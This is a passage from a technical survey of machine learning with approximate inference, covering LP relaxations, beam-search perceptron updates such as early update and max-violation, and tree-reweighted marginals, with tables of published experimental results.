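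A solver should arguably guarantee a fraction of the improvement still available, rather than a fraction of the best score. *Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Optimization for Structural SVMs* (2012) describes another training algorithm, which still converges with an approximate solver and only slows down by a factor of 1/ν², where ν is the share of the remaining duality gap that the solver captures. This is roughly its share of the available improvement. Suppose the best output's score, with its loss added, is 100, and the constraints already found account for 95. A solver with ν = ½ must return an output scoring at least 97.5. A solver that guarantees 90 per cent of the best score may return one scoring 90, which contributes nothing because it is below the 95 already reached. As training approaches the optimum, the available improvement shrinks to zero, and a guarantee of 90 per cent of the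 best score becomes useless.

Another advantage of overgenerating solvers is that they can stop early without underestimating the loss. *Learning Efficiently with Approximate Inference via Dual Losses* (Meshi, Sontag and colleagues, 2010) replaced the relaxation's maximisation with its dual, a minimisation whose value is never below the relaxed optimum, so stopping early can only make the estimated loss too high. The algorithm runs ten rounds of message passing on an example and then updates θ, without solving the linear program. With yes-or-no labels, it provably converges to the best parameters for the relaxed objective. On the dataset with 14 labels, it reached them 6 times faster than a method that solved every linear program and 43 times faster than cutting planes. *End-to-End Training of Hybrid CNN-CRF Models for Stereo* (2016) later also used relaxed inference as an upper bound on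 the loss, to train a deep network for stereo vision.

### Crossing the training solver with the prediction solver

Finley and Joachims tested how much of this matters in practice using multi-label classification, where one input can carry several labels. For example, a news article may be about both Iraq and oil. Their model has a yes-or-no variable for each label, a score for each label given the input, and a score for each pair of labels that occur together. Every label interacts with every other, so the graph has many cycles.

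They used four real datasets (Scene, Yeast, Reuters and Mediamill) and two artificial ones. They cut Reuters and Mediamill down to their ten most common labels, so no dataset had more than 14. With so few labels, a program can find the exact answer by trying every labelling, of which there are at most 16,384. They trained a model with each of five solvers: greedy search, belief propagation, a solver that picks the better of those two answers, exhaustive search and the LP relaxation. They then tested each model with all five solvers, which gives 25 results per dataset.

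An ordinary experiment uses one solver for both training and prediction, so a bad result could come from either step. Here, the exact-prediction column shows which step caused it. A model that does badly even with exact prediction has bad parameters. If it does well with exact prediction but badly with another solver, its parameters are fine and the errors come from that solver.

The table gives the percentage of wrong test labels, first with exact prediction and then with relaxed prediction. The best constant answer uses the same labelling for every input.

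| Dataset | Best constant answer | Trained with belief propagation | Trained with exact inference | Trained with the relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 18.10 | 10.42 / 10.49 | 10.06 / 10.20 | 10.49 / 10.49 |
| Yeast | 25.09 | 24.32 / 24.32 | 20.23 / 45.90 | 20.48 / 20.49 |
| Reuters | 15.80 | 15.80 / 15.80 | 5.59 / 5.62 | 6.38 / 6.38 |
| Mediamill | 25.37 | 22.83 / 22.83 | 18.75 / 36.83 | 18.21 / 18.29 |
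| Synth1 | 16.34 | 13.94 / 13.94 | 6.86 / 6.86 | 8.94 / 8.94 |
| Synth2 | 10.00 | 10.00 / 10.00 | 7.04 / 17.80 | 5.83 / 6.29 |

On Reuters, the model trained with belief propagation gets 15.80 per cent of labels wrong with all five predictors. Always giving the best constant answer has the same loss, so training achieved nothing, and a better solver at test time can't help. The same happened on Synth2 and nearly happened on Yeast. Scene is the exception; belief propagation trained a good model there.

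In Finley and Joachims's experiments, a solver's average performance on random problems was a poor guide to its value in training. On 1,000 such problems, belief propagation found the best labelling more often than greedy search did, but some of its misses were far from the best. Finley and Joachims blame those misses for the damage to training, because they made the most violated constraint look satisfied, so training stopped. The relaxation did terribly on the same problems because it left many variables at ½, which had to be filled in at random, yet it trained some of the best models.

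Mediamill shows the opposite fault. The exact-trained model has a loss of 18.75 with exact prediction, so its parameters are good, but its loss is 36.83 with relaxed prediction, much worse than the constant answer. The relaxation-trained model has a loss between 18.21 and 18.50 with every predictor.

### Why relaxed training removes fractional labels

The relaxed predictions do badly because most of their labels are undecided. On Yeast, the relaxation leaves 84.30 per cent of labels at ½ with the exact-trained model, but only 0.43 per cent with the relaxation-trained one. Each ½ counts as half a mistake whatever the correct label is, so undecided labels account for about 42 of the exact-trained model's 45.90 points of loss.

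Finley and Joachims think this is also why relaxed training works. A fractional labelling always has some loss, so the constraints push its score below that of the correct labelling. Exact training has no constraints on fractional labellings, so it does nothing to lower their scores.

Training with the relaxation also helps when a different solver makes the predictions. On Synth2, belief propagation has a loss of 25.71 with the exact-trained model but only 6.63 with the relaxation-trained one. The relaxation Finley and Joachims used gives a label a whole-number value only when that value is optimal. They suggest that parameters which make the answer easy to find for such a conservative solver make it easy to find for all the others.

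Meshi and colleagues prefer the explanation from the previous section, in which relaxed training directly shrinks the gap between the relaxed and exact optima, and they emphasise scores rather than losses. Their experiment with random labels fits both accounts, though, since random labels are whole numbers and a fractional labelling still has a loss. They did rule out that these relaxations are simply easy, because with randomly chosen parameters the relaxation was never exact in 20 trials.

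They also found that exact training does not always cause trouble. It left the relaxation exact on almost no inputs in Yeast, but on almost all inputs in Scene and in a task that separated horses from background in photographs with about 58,000 pixel variables each. They guess that Scene's inputs nearly determine each label separately, so the pair scores hardly matter. When they added noise to the inputs, which forces the model to rely on pairs, Scene began to behave like Yeast. The results on the two artificial datasets also fit this explanation. Exact training leaves no fractional labels on Synth1, which is learnable without pair scores, but leaves 27.92 per cent of labels fractional on Synth2, which is not.

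Parsing experiments by Martins and colleagues show how much computing time whole-number solutions can save. For each training update, their algorithm chose at random between the relaxation and an exact solver. On Slovene, exact parsing took 19.33 seconds per sentence after training with only exact updates, 4.16 seconds when a quarter of the updates were relaxed, and 1.11 seconds when all were. (The shares of whole-number solutions in the previous section come from this experiment and count words, not sentences.) Exact integer-programming solvers start from the relaxation and search from there, so they finish sooner when it is nearly right. Training with the relaxation may therefore be useful even when predictions will be made with an exact solver.

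Relaxed training hardly changed the accuracy of a simple parser that scores each link separately. With exact prediction, the parser got 89.80 per cent of Danish words right after relaxed training and 89.86 per cent after exact training. On Dutch, relaxed training was slightly ahead, at 83.55 per cent to 83.15. The relaxation also made it feasible to train a richer parser, for which exact training was intractable. The richer parser reached 91.18 per cent on Danish and 85.57 per cent on Dutch.

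Martins and colleagues also proved that the relaxed training loss on an example exceeds the exact one by at most (1 + ‖θ‖√N)L, where N depends on the size of the features and L is the greatest distance from any fractional point to its nearest valid labelling. If the share of relaxed updates falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of updates so far, the influence of the relaxation vanishes in the long run.

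Later theory looked for properties that make relaxations exact. One possible property is stability, which means that the best labelling stays the best even if the scores change by a limited factor. *Block Stability for MAP Inference* (2018) found large stable blocks in standard computer-vision problems, but most of those scores were set by hand, and the paper leaves open whether training could encourage stability. *Beyond Perturbation Stability* (2021) showed that the relaxation still recovers most of the best labelling when a stable problem is slightly corrupted. Neither paper explains why learned scores would be stable.

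### Evidence in favour of inexact solvers

The test losses support overgenerating solvers less strongly than the theorems do. Under exact prediction on Reuters, relaxed training gives a test loss of 6.38 and exact training 5.59. Training with the better of greedy search and belief propagation, which is undergenerating, gives 4.49. A model with no pair scores gives 4.96, which is also lower than exact training with them. An exact solver minimises the training objective, which is only a stand-in for the test loss. Finley and Joachims also chose C separately for each solver, which may account for some of these differences.

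They then built an artificial undergenerating solver of known quality. It finds the best output by exhaustive search, then returns a different output with about ρ times the best score. The table shows the test loss of models trained with this solver, all using exact inference for prediction.

| Dataset | ρ = 1 | 0.975 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 10.06 | 11.45 | 10.72 | 10.74 | 11.08 | 12.28 |
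| Yeast | 20.23 | 20.56 | 20.98 | 20.14 | 26.26 | 22.31 |
| Reuters | 5.59 | 4.99 | 5.68 | 5.51 | 6.28 | 5.69 |
| Mediamill | 18.75 | 18.40 | 19.66 | 17.84 | 30.01 | 30.42 |
| Synth1 | 6.86 | 12.72 | 6.64 | 13.19 | 8.69 | 10.92 |
| Synth2 | 7.04 | 6.76 | 7.90 | 8.84 | 11.57 | 13.68 |

At 90 per cent of the optimum, approximate training does about as well as exact training on the four real datasets, and better on Mediamill. Results on Reuters are barely worse even at 50 per cent. On Synth1, the loss nearly doubles at ρ = 0.975, recovers at 0.95 and doubles again at 0.9. So knowing ρ is not enough to predict the outcome, even on a problem with only six labels.

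The artificial solver falls short by about the same proportion every time, while belief propagation is often perfect and occasionally far off. Together with the Reuters result, this suggests that rare large misses do more harm than steady small ones, although none of these experiments varied the two separately.

Wu, Lan and colleagues defended undergenerating solvers on theoretical grounds in *A Learning Error Analysis for Structured Prediction with Approximate Inference* (2017). They split a model's error into the error of the best possible parameters (approximation error) and the extra error from learning on a limited sample (estimation error). An undergenerating solver may have a smaller estimation error than exact inference, and its approximation error may be smaller or larger.

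Their example for approximation error is a solver that always returns the second-best output. Each of two inputs has three possible outputs, whose feature vectors form an equilateral triangle centered on the origin. If the feature vectors of the two correct outputs point in opposite directions, no θ ranks both first, but a θ at right angles to them ranks both second, so the second-best solver gets both inputs right. If the two vectors are 60 degrees apart, exact inference can get both right and the second-best solver can't. A bad solver therefore defines a different family of predictors, which suits some data better than the exact solver's family does.

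The argument compares only upper bounds on the estimation errors, so the errors themselves could be ordered differently. Wu and colleagues also state that overgenerating solvers have a smaller approximation error than exact inference. This cannot be true of every relaxation, because exact inference solves the triangle example and the relaxation cannot.

They proposed multiplying the correct output's features by a tunable constant ρ in the perceptron update, giving θ + ρΦ(x, y*) − Φ(x, ŷ). With ρ slightly below 1, a greedy tagger did about as well as the standard perceptron with exact inference, and it ran 18 times faster than Viterbi. In parsing, values slightly above 1 sometimes worked best. A solver that only misses outputs can't exceed the best score, so in those cases ρ was probably a general tuning constant, not a measure of the solver's quality.

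### Solvers inside neural networks

Since 2025, much of this work has been on neural networks that pass their outputs to a combinatorial solver. In decision-focused learning, for example, a network predicts the rewards in a planning problem, the solver computes a plan from them, and the network is trained to improve that plan. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) proves that its training method leads to nearly optimal plans if the LP relaxation always has a whole-number solution. Without that assumption, the guarantee includes an error term for the gap between the relaxed and the true optimum.

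Local search is a common heuristic for problems too hard for exact solvers. It repeatedly makes a small change to a valid plan and decides whether to keep it. In *Learning with Local Search MCMC Layers*, Vivier-Ardisson, Blondel and Parmentier (2025) adapted this undergenerating solver for training by changing the rule for accepting a move. The search always accepts some moves to worse plans, with a probability that depends on how much worse they are and on how the search proposes moves. In the long run it then visits each plan with a known probability, so its output is an approximate sample rather than a failed attempt to find the best plan. They proved that training with a suitable loss converges despite the bias from stopping the search early, and applied the method to vehicle routing with time windows.

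*Fast Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Parallel Oracles* (2026) trains without using correct outputs. A network proposes several sets of scores, an exact or approximate solver turns each set into a valid solution, and training uses the true objective values of those solutions. Prediction follows the same procedure and keeps the best solution. A solver that misses good solutions still limits what the network can learn. However, training has no constraints for the solver to overlook, and the value it assigns to each solution is correct.

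## Beam search and greedy search during training

In language processing, the most common undergenerating solvers are greedy search and beam search, which build an output from left to right. Beam search keeps a list, called the beam, of the b highest-scoring partial outputs, or prefixes. At each step it extends every prefix in every allowed way, scores the results and keeps the best b. Greedy search is beam search with b = 1. With 45 tags and a beam of eight, the program scores 360 extensions per word regardless of how many earlier tags the features use, whereas the Viterbi algorithm does 45 times as much work for each additional earlier tag.

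The search can't recover a prefix it has dropped. If the correct output has a low-scoring prefix, the search may drop that prefix even if the complete output would have scored highest. In that case, perceptron training changes θ to correct an error caused by the search.

### An update that corrects the wrong thing

In the sentence "fruit flies like bananas", about what insects eat, the correct tags are N N V N, where N is a noun and V is a verb. The other reading, modelled on "time flies like an arrow", is N V P N, where P is a preposition. If we assume that a sentence has exactly one verb, these are the only two taggings. The model has two parameters: p, which it adds to a tagging's score for every verb, and q, which it adds when "like" is a verb. In this example, earlier training has left both at 1.

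| Tagging | Features | Score after "fruit flies" | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| N N V N (correct) | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| N V P N | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The parameters rank the correct tagging first. Greedy search, however, has to commit to a tag at "flies", where the verb scores 1 and the noun 0, so it returns N V P N. The perceptron then adds (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), which raises q to 2. But the choice at "flies" depends only on p, which is still 1. On the next pass the search makes the same mistake and q rises to 3, and this repeats forever. Greedy search would have succeeded with any negative p.

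Huang, Fayong and Guo (2012), in *Structured Perceptron with Inexact Search*, call this an invalid update. They define a violation as a wrong output that scores at least as high as the correct one under the current θ, and an update is valid only if it uses a violation. This is the condition θ · d ≤ 0 from the proof of the perceptron mistake bound. Huang and colleagues noticed that the proof places no other condition on the solver, so it can use any method that finds a violation, even if some other wrong output scores higher.

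### Updating on a prefix

One way to find a violation is to compare prefixes instead of complete outputs. *Incremental Parsing with the Perceptron Algorithm* (Collins and Roark, 2004) does this with a rule called early update. When the correct prefix falls off the beam, the program stops searching, updates θ with the correct prefix and a higher-scoring one from the beam, and moves on to the next sentence. This update is always valid because every prefix on the beam scores at least as high as the one that fell off.

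In the example, the correct prefix N N has features (0, 0) and N V has (1, 0), so early update subtracts 1 from p. If the search breaks ties in favour of the verb, p is −1 after two such updates, and greedy search gets the sentence right.

Collins and Roark found that early update greatly improved their parser, but they left its formal justification to future work. Early update also shortens each pass, since an untrained parser stops after a few words on most sentences. But the parser gets little training on the ends of sentences. Huang and colleagues note that parsers trained this way often need 15 to 40 passes over the data, compared with 5 to 10 for an ordinary perceptron.

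Their alternatives let the search run to the end of the sentence and then choose where to update. Suppose a sentence has six words, the beam holds two prefixes, and the correct prefix's score minus the top prefix's score develops like this:

| Prefix length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference | 0 | −1 | −2 | −5 | −1 | +3 |

The correct prefix is second on the beam at length 2 and falls off at length 3, so early update uses length 3. Max-violation update uses length 4, where the correct prefix is furthest behind in score. Latest update uses length 5, the longest prefix that is still a violation. The standard perceptron uses all six words, and its update is invalid because the correct output scores 3 higher than the beam's output. A hybrid rule makes the standard update when it is valid and the early update otherwise, so here it would use length 3.

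### What the proof now assumes

Each of these rules chooses d so that θ · d ≤ 0, which is half of what the perceptron proof needs. The other half is a unit vector U with U · d ≥ γ for every d that training might use. Since d is now a difference between prefixes, U has to score the correct prefix at least γ above every wrong prefix of the same length. Huang and colleagues call data with such a U beam-separable. Training then makes at most R²/γ² updates, where R is the largest norm of a difference between prefixes. Greedy search needs a weaker condition, because U only has to separate the correct prefix from wrong prefixes that differ from it in the last tag alone.

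Beam-separable data are always separable in the ordinary sense, because complete outputs are among the prefixes compared. Data that meet the greedy condition may not be, because that condition ignores outputs that go wrong early and then recover. Data can also be separable in the ordinary sense and fail both conditions. Huang and colleagues' counterexample is the sentence "fruit flies fly", with tags N N V and a full stop, where "flies" and "fly" can each be a noun or a verb. One parameter counts nouns that follow nouns, and the other counts verbs just before the full stop. Exact inference tags the sentence correctly with parameters (1, 2). The standard perceptron with greedy search never converges, because the first parameter alternates between −1 and 0 while the second grows without limit.

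Early update also fails to converge on this sentence. The first parameter must be positive for greedy search to label "flies" as a noun, but negative for it to label "fly" as a verb. The second parameter could resolve the conflict, but it has no effect until the full stop, which is too late. No update rule can help here, because no parameters work reliably with greedy search.

A beam of two does find the correct tagging at (1, 2). After three words it holds N N N with score 2 and N N V with score 1, and at the full stop the correct tagging gains 2 and finishes with the highest score. The data are still not beam-separable, because N N V scored lower than N N N after three words. Beam-separability requires the correct prefix to lead at every length, while the search only requires it to stay on the beam until the end. Training can therefore still succeed when the condition fails.

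### Tagging and parsing results

Huang and colleagues tested the rules on part-of-speech tagging, where exact search is possible, and on dependency parsing with features that make it infeasible. In tagging with greedy search, the standard perceptron reached 96.27 per cent accuracy on held-out sentences, while early update and max-violation both reached 96.97. With a beam of seven, the difference nearly disappeared, with the standard perceptron at 97.17 and max-violation at 97.20. Accuracy on the test set was 97.28 after 162 minutes of exact training, 97.33 after 26 minutes of max-violation with a beam of two, and 97.35 after 37 minutes of early update with a beam of four.

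Parsing was much harder on the standard perceptron. With a beam of eight, the results were:

| Update | Passes | Training time (hours) | Held-out accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0.4 | 78.99 | 79.14 |
| Early | 38 | 15.4 | 92.24 | 92.09 |
| Hybrid | 11 | 5.6 | 92.26 | 91.95 |
| Latest | 9 | 4.5 | 92.06 | 91.96 |
| Max-violation | 12 | 5.5 | 92.32 | 92.18 |

The number of passes is how many each method took to reach its best result on the held-out set. The standard perceptron did best after its first pass. With greedy search it reached only 60.04 per cent.

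The share of invalid updates explains the contrast between the two tasks. In tagging, it fell quickly to zero as the beam widened, but in parsing it levelled off at about half of all standard updates. The choice among the valid rules matters much less for accuracy, changing it by about a quarter of a point, and mainly affects speed. Max-violation took about a third as long as early update in parsing, but in tagging it shortened the time by only 11 minutes out of 37.

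### Learning parameters that steer the search

Early update takes the search as given and changes the training rule. Another approach is to make good search the goal of learning. *Learning as Search Optimization* (Daumé III and Marcu, 2005) proposed training a score only to keep at least one correct prefix on the beam and to make the search return a correct output first. When the last correct prefix falls off the beam, the method (LaSO) updates θ, clears the beam, puts the correct prefix back and continues with the same sentence. Unlike early update, it therefore trains on every part of the sentence. It assumes that the program can tell whether a prefix can still lead to the correct output, which is easy in tagging because there is only one correct prefix of each length.

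On a task that combined tagging with dividing sentences into phrases, LaSO with a beam of ten and a margin requirement had an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 94.4, compared with 93.1 for early update and 92.5 for standard updates. LaSO scored 93.5 with plain perceptron updates, so the margin requirement may account for much of its lead over early update.

Exact search is possible when the task is phrase division alone. On that task, LaSO with a margin scored 94.3 after about two hours of training with a beam of five, and 94.4 after twenty hours with exact search.

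The learned parameters suit the beam size used in training. Greedy search in both training and prediction gave a score of 93.9 on the combined task. Using a beam of five in just one of the two lowered the score to 92.8 or 90.5, depending on which. Daumé III and Marcu suggest that when search errors cause much of the loss, much of what the model learns is how to avoid them, and searching with a different beam size produces different errors.

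They also stated a mistake bound that assumed only that some parameters make the search succeed, but the bound was wrong. *Learning Linear Ranking Functions for Beam Search with Application to Planning* (Xu, Fern and Yoon, 2009) gives a counterexample with a beam of two. With good parameters, the search drops a certain wrong prefix at the first step. Training starts from θ = 0, where all scores tie, and the search keeps that prefix. At the next step, two of its extensions push the correct prefix off the beam. These extensions have the same features as the correct prefix, so the update is zero and θ never changes. The original theorem did not account for the effect of θ on which prefixes compete with the correct one.

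Xu and colleagues restored the bound for breadth-first beam search, the kind described here, under a condition that amounts to beam separability. They then relaxed the condition for wider beams. Suppose that at every length some unit vector U scores the correct prefix at least δ₁ above all but b′ of the wrong prefixes, and scores none of those b′ more than δ₂ above the correct one. Training with any beam wider than (1 + δ₂/δ₁)b′ then makes a bounded number of updates, with a lower bound for wider beams, and ends with parameters that keep the correct output on the beam. For "fruit flies fly", the direction (1, 2) gives b′ = 1 and δ₂ = δ₁, so the guarantee covers every beam wider than two.

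### Learning without a highest-scoring output

*Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé III, Langford and Marcu, 2009) goes further and drops the idea of a best-scoring output. Its method, Searn, learns a policy, which is a classifier that chooses the next tag using the sentence and the tags chosen so far. At prediction time the classifier has to work from its own earlier choices, which may be wrong, so the simpler approach of training it only on correct histories can go badly. The paper cites a theorem by Matti Kääriäinen showing that, on some two-label problems, a classifier that errs 1 per cent of the time on correct histories gets about 29 per cent of labels wrong when it relies on its own earlier choices.

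Searn starts with a policy that looks up the right answer in the training data. In each round it does the following:

1. It runs the current policy on every training sentence.
2. At each position it tries every possible tag, lets the policy complete the sentence, and records how much loss each tag leads to.
3. It trains a new classifier to choose tags with low recorded loss.
4. It mixes the new classifier into the policy, so that each decision uses it with a small probability β.

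Searn gradually reduces the starting policy's influence and removes it at the end. The method needs a good starting policy, a loss computable for any output, and a classifier that generalises well. Invalid updates can't occur because the training signal is the loss of a completed output, not a comparison of model scores.

For outputs of length T, Daumé III and colleagues proved that the final policy's loss is at most

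L(π) + 2T ln T · ℓ + (1 + ln T) c / T,

where L(π) is the starting policy's loss, ℓ the classifiers' average loss and c the expected loss of the worst possible output. The guarantee is loose. If the loss counts wrong tags in a twenty-word sentence, c is 20 and the last term alone allows four wrong tags. The theorem also sets β = 1/T³ and requires 2T³ ln T rounds, or about 48,000 for twenty words. In practice, the designers chose a much larger β and stopped according to results on held-out data.

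### Beam search in the training of neural networks

A neural network that generates text one word at a time usually trains on correct histories and then predicts with beam search. Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, adapted LaSO to use beam search during training. Their loss is positive whenever the correct prefix does not outscore the lowest-ranked prefix on the beam by a margin, and the search then restarts from the correct prefix. At the last word, the correct output must outscore the best wrong one. A complete output that the network already ranks well ahead therefore can't trigger an update merely because the search dropped it earlier. The perceptron bound does not carry over, because a network's score is not linear in its parameters.

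With a beam of five at test time, the method raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, from 29.8 to 33.2 for putting shuffled words in order and from 24.03 to 26.36 for German–English translation. In parsing, the share of words attached to the right head rose from 88.53 to 91.00 per cent. With greedy search, however, the same parser scored 86.91 per cent, slightly below the ordinary parser's 87.33. Results also depended on the match between the training and test beams. For word ordering, raising the training beam from 2 to 11 lowered BLEU on development data from 30.59 to 26.88 with greedy search, but raised it from 30.26 to 34.88 with a beam of ten.

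Wiseman and Rush's network learned nothing useful from a random start, so they first trained it in the ordinary way. They then trained it with a beam of two, widening the beam by one every two passes through the training data. Training with a beam of six processed about a ninth as many words per second as ordinary training. They were surprised that early update did not work well even after the preliminary training, and they did not determine why.

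The computation that search requires during training is still an obstacle for much larger models. In *BEAR*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models that recommend products by generating a title one token (a word or part of one) at a time. These models train without search and predict with beam search. In one illustration, the title "Bocchi the Rock!" has the highest probability of any item, 23 per cent. But its first token has a probability of only 25 per cent, behind "A" with 45 and "The" with 30, so a beam search that keeps two candidates drops the title at the first step. On real data, a search with a beam of ten lost over 80 per cent of the correct items that the model ranked in its top ten.

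Running beam search during training would have made training more than 4.45 times slower, so Yang and colleagues used a condition that takes less computation, which is that each correct token must rank among the top b choices for the next token, given the correct tokens before it. An item must meet this condition to survive beam search, but it can still be dropped because prefixes also compete with one another. Failures of this condition caused over 70 per cent of the cases in which beam search dropped the correct item, and training the model to avoid them improved recommendations by 12.5 per cent on average over earlier methods.

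*APAO* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by adding a loss on prefixes and giving most weight to the prefix that is currently weakest. This resembles max-violation, except that the competing prefixes come from randomly sampled items instead of a search. Both papers report the kind of search error that causes invalid updates, but in their models it causes harm at prediction time, because neither method runs a search during training.

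*Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO* (2025) combines beam search with reinforcement learning to break polynomials into simpler ones. Its model got about 90 per cent of numbers, variables and operators right but did little better than chance on plus and minus signs. Beam search suits this kind of error because it can keep the reliable parts and try different signs.

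A better score for prefixes does not necessarily make beam search reliable. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives examples in which beam search misses good outputs unless the beam is exponentially wide, even though the guiding function has no estimation error. In one example with 40-token outputs, a beam of 524,288 is still too narrow. Even greedy search would be exact if the guiding function gave the best reward still reachable from each prefix, but computing that reward means solving the original search problem.

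## Using the same approximate marginals for training and prediction

In the LaSO experiments, greedy search worked better when both training and prediction used it, and the two-step coin sampler matched the data although its model was wrong. Both cases suggest using one approximation for training and prediction, so that the errors cancel. For solvers that compute marginals, a fairly complete theory explains when this works, which depends mainly on whether the approximation is convex.

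### Moment matching

With exact inference, moment matching means that the model's marginals at the fitted parameters equal the frequencies in the data. With an approximate solver, it means that the solver's marginals equal those frequencies, and the fitted parameters are then usually wrong.

A model is useful because it can combine what it learned with new evidence, such as a noisy image. Reproducing the training frequencies is not useful in itself, since the program can look them up. So parameters that make the solver's marginals match those frequencies have to exist, and the marginals also have to stay close to the right ones when new evidence is added.

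A four-node example shows both requirements. Each node is +1 or −1, and every node is linked to every other, which gives six pairs. A pair adds J to the score if its nodes agree and subtracts J if they differ. The data come from this model with J = 0.4. The two labellings in which all nodes agree each have weight exp(6J) = 11.02, the eight in which one node differs from the rest each have weight 1, and the six with an even split each have weight exp(−2J) = 0.45. Each node is therefore +1 half the time, and any given pair agrees 82.3 per cent of the time.

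### An approximation built from trees

Approximate marginals usually come from an optimisation problem. For any model of this kind,

log Z(θ) = max over μ of [θ · μ + H(μ)],

where μ is a set of marginals and H(μ) is the largest entropy (a measure of randomness) of any distribution with those marginals. The μ that attains the maximum is the model's true set of marginals. On a large graph with cycles, nobody can solve this problem efficiently, because H has no simple formula and because it takes too many constraints to describe which marginals are possible.

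The usual approximation keeps only local constraints, which require each pair's probabilities to be consistent with those of its two nodes. These constraints allow some impossible answers. On a triangle of binary nodes, for example, they allow every pair to disagree all the time, although at least two of the three nodes must always agree. The solver's answers are therefore called pseudomarginals.

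The entropy also needs an approximation. On a tree, it equals the sum of the nodes' entropies minus the mutual information of each edge, which measures how much one end reveals about the other. Tree-reweighted message passing averages this formula over the graph's spanning trees, the trees that connect all the nodes using the graph's own edges:

H(μ) ≈ Σ Hᵢ − Σ ρᵢⱼ Iᵢⱼ.

Here Hᵢ is the entropy of node i, Iᵢⱼ is the mutual information of edge ij, and ρᵢⱼ is the share of spanning trees that contain that edge. This function is strictly concave, so the approximate problem has exactly one solution, which a modified form of belief propagation computes.

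*Estimating the "Wrong" Graphical Model* (Wainwright, 2006) studies training that maximises a likelihood in which a convex approximation replaces log Z. Because the approximation is convex and its gradient is the solver's marginals, those marginals always match the data's at the fitted parameters. But on a graph with cycles, the fitted parameters generally converge to the wrong values, however much data there is.

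With the tree-reweighted approximation, each fitted interaction is ρᵢⱼ times what it would be if the graph were a tree. In the four-node example, a coupling of ½ log(0.823/0.177) = 0.768 would make an isolated pair agree 82.3 per cent of the time. Each spanning tree uses three of the six edges, so ρ = ½ and the fitted coupling is 0.384, compared with a true value of 0.4. The last column of the table shows what happens when we then observe that node 1 is +1.

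| Solver and coupling | A pair agrees | Node 2 is +1, given that node 1 is |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, true (0.4) | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Exact, fitted (0.384) | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Tree-reweighted, true (0.4) | 83.2% | 78.8% |
| Tree-reweighted, fitted (0.384) | 82.3% | 77.7% |

The errors in the solver and the coupling cancel completely when there is no evidence, but not when node 1 is known. In that case, the true coupling gives a slightly better answer.

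### Why the match survives weak evidence

Wainwright's argument for why the errors nearly cancel when the evidence is weak is short. Let θ* be the true parameters and θ̂ the fitted ones. Write μ(θ) for the exact marginals and τ(θ) for the solver's. New evidence adds the same vector γ to both sets of parameters. Moment matching gives τ(θ̂) = μ(θ*), so the exact and approximate marginals start at the same point, and any later error comes from their responding differently to γ. Therefore

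‖τ(θ̂ + γ) − μ(θ* + γ)‖ ≤ L‖γ‖

for some constant L. If the solver uses the true parameters instead, it starts from τ(θ*), which is generally wrong before any evidence arrives.

The constant L exists only if small changes in the parameters cause proportionately small changes in the marginals. Exact marginals always have this stability property. Wainwright proved that approximate marginals also have it if the entropy approximation is strongly concave, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive number. The tree-reweighted entropy is strongly concave if every edge appears in at least one tree with positive weight.

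Convexity alone does not guarantee that the solution to an inference problem is stable. *The Benefits of Learning with Strongly Convex Approximate Inference* (London, Huang and Getoor, 2015) points out that the solution of a linear program can jump when the scores change slightly. The LP relaxations in earlier sections are the extreme case because their objectives have no curvature.

London and colleagues also extended the theory to finite training sets. With m training examples and curvature κ, their bound on the error of the learned marginals is proportional to 1/(κ√m). Wainwright's guaranteed value of κ shrinks as the graph grows, so the bound is weak for large graphs. For example, an eight-by-eight grid has 64 nodes and 112 edges, for a total of 176. If κ is about 1/176, then, ignoring constants, the bound is uninformative with fewer than about 31,000 examples.

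They therefore designed entropy approximations whose curvature can be set in advance, regardless of the graph's size. In experiments on grids, these approximations reduced the error of learned marginals by over 40 per cent. If the curvature is extremely high, however, the solver gives nearly uniform marginals whatever the parameters are.

### The denoising experiments

Wainwright tested the idea on a grid of 64 nodes. Each node has a hidden label, +1 or −1, and the label determines which of two normal distributions a number at that node comes from. The program observes

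Y = αZ + √(1 − α²) W,

where Z is the number to recover, W is noise, and α runs from 0 (only noise) to 1 (no noise). The score is the percentage by which the mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor, which knows the true parameters and computes exact marginals.

In the first experiment, tree-reweighted message passing made predictions from either the true parameters or the wrong ones it had fitted. The interactions favoured agreement, with strengths drawn at random between 0 and 0.7. For α up to about 0.40, the wrong parameters gave better predictions. Above that, the true ones were slightly better.

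This fits the theory. When α is near 0, the evidence barely shifts the parameters, so the training and prediction errors cancel. When α is near 1, the observation nearly determines the answer, so the marginals hardly matter. Wainwright's bound on the extra error goes to zero as α approaches 0 or 1, but for values in between it is far larger than the errors he measured.

The second experiment compared the tree-reweighted method with two others. One used ordinary belief propagation for both training and prediction, and the other treated each node separately, ignoring the interactions. With weak interactions, belief propagation was slightly better than the tree-reweighted method, and both lost less than 1 per cent. With strong interactions, belief propagation's loss rose to as much as 50 per cent, and on noisy observations it could do worse than treating each node separately. The tree-reweighted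 method stayed stable throughout.

Belief propagation still converged in these runs, so non-convergence does not explain the loss. Wainwright found that this kind of sudden deterioration began when belief propagation acquired several fixed points, in related models where theory predicts when that happens.

### The Bethe free energy

Ordinary belief propagation also has an entropy approximation behind it. It is the tree-reweighted formula with every ρ set to 1, and so it treats a graph with cycles as if it were a tree. The Bethe free energy is

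F(μ) = −θ · μ − (Σ Hᵢ − Σ Iᵢⱼ),

and every stable fixed point of belief propagation is a local minimum of it. (A fixed point is stable if messages that start near it return to it.) On a tree, the formula is exact. On a graph with many cycles, it can be badly wrong. If the four nodes always agree and are +1 half the time, each node's entropy is log 2 and so is each pair's mutual information. The formula gives (4 − 6) log 2, a negative number, while the true entropy is log 2. With ρ = ½, it gives (4 − 3) log 2, which is correct.

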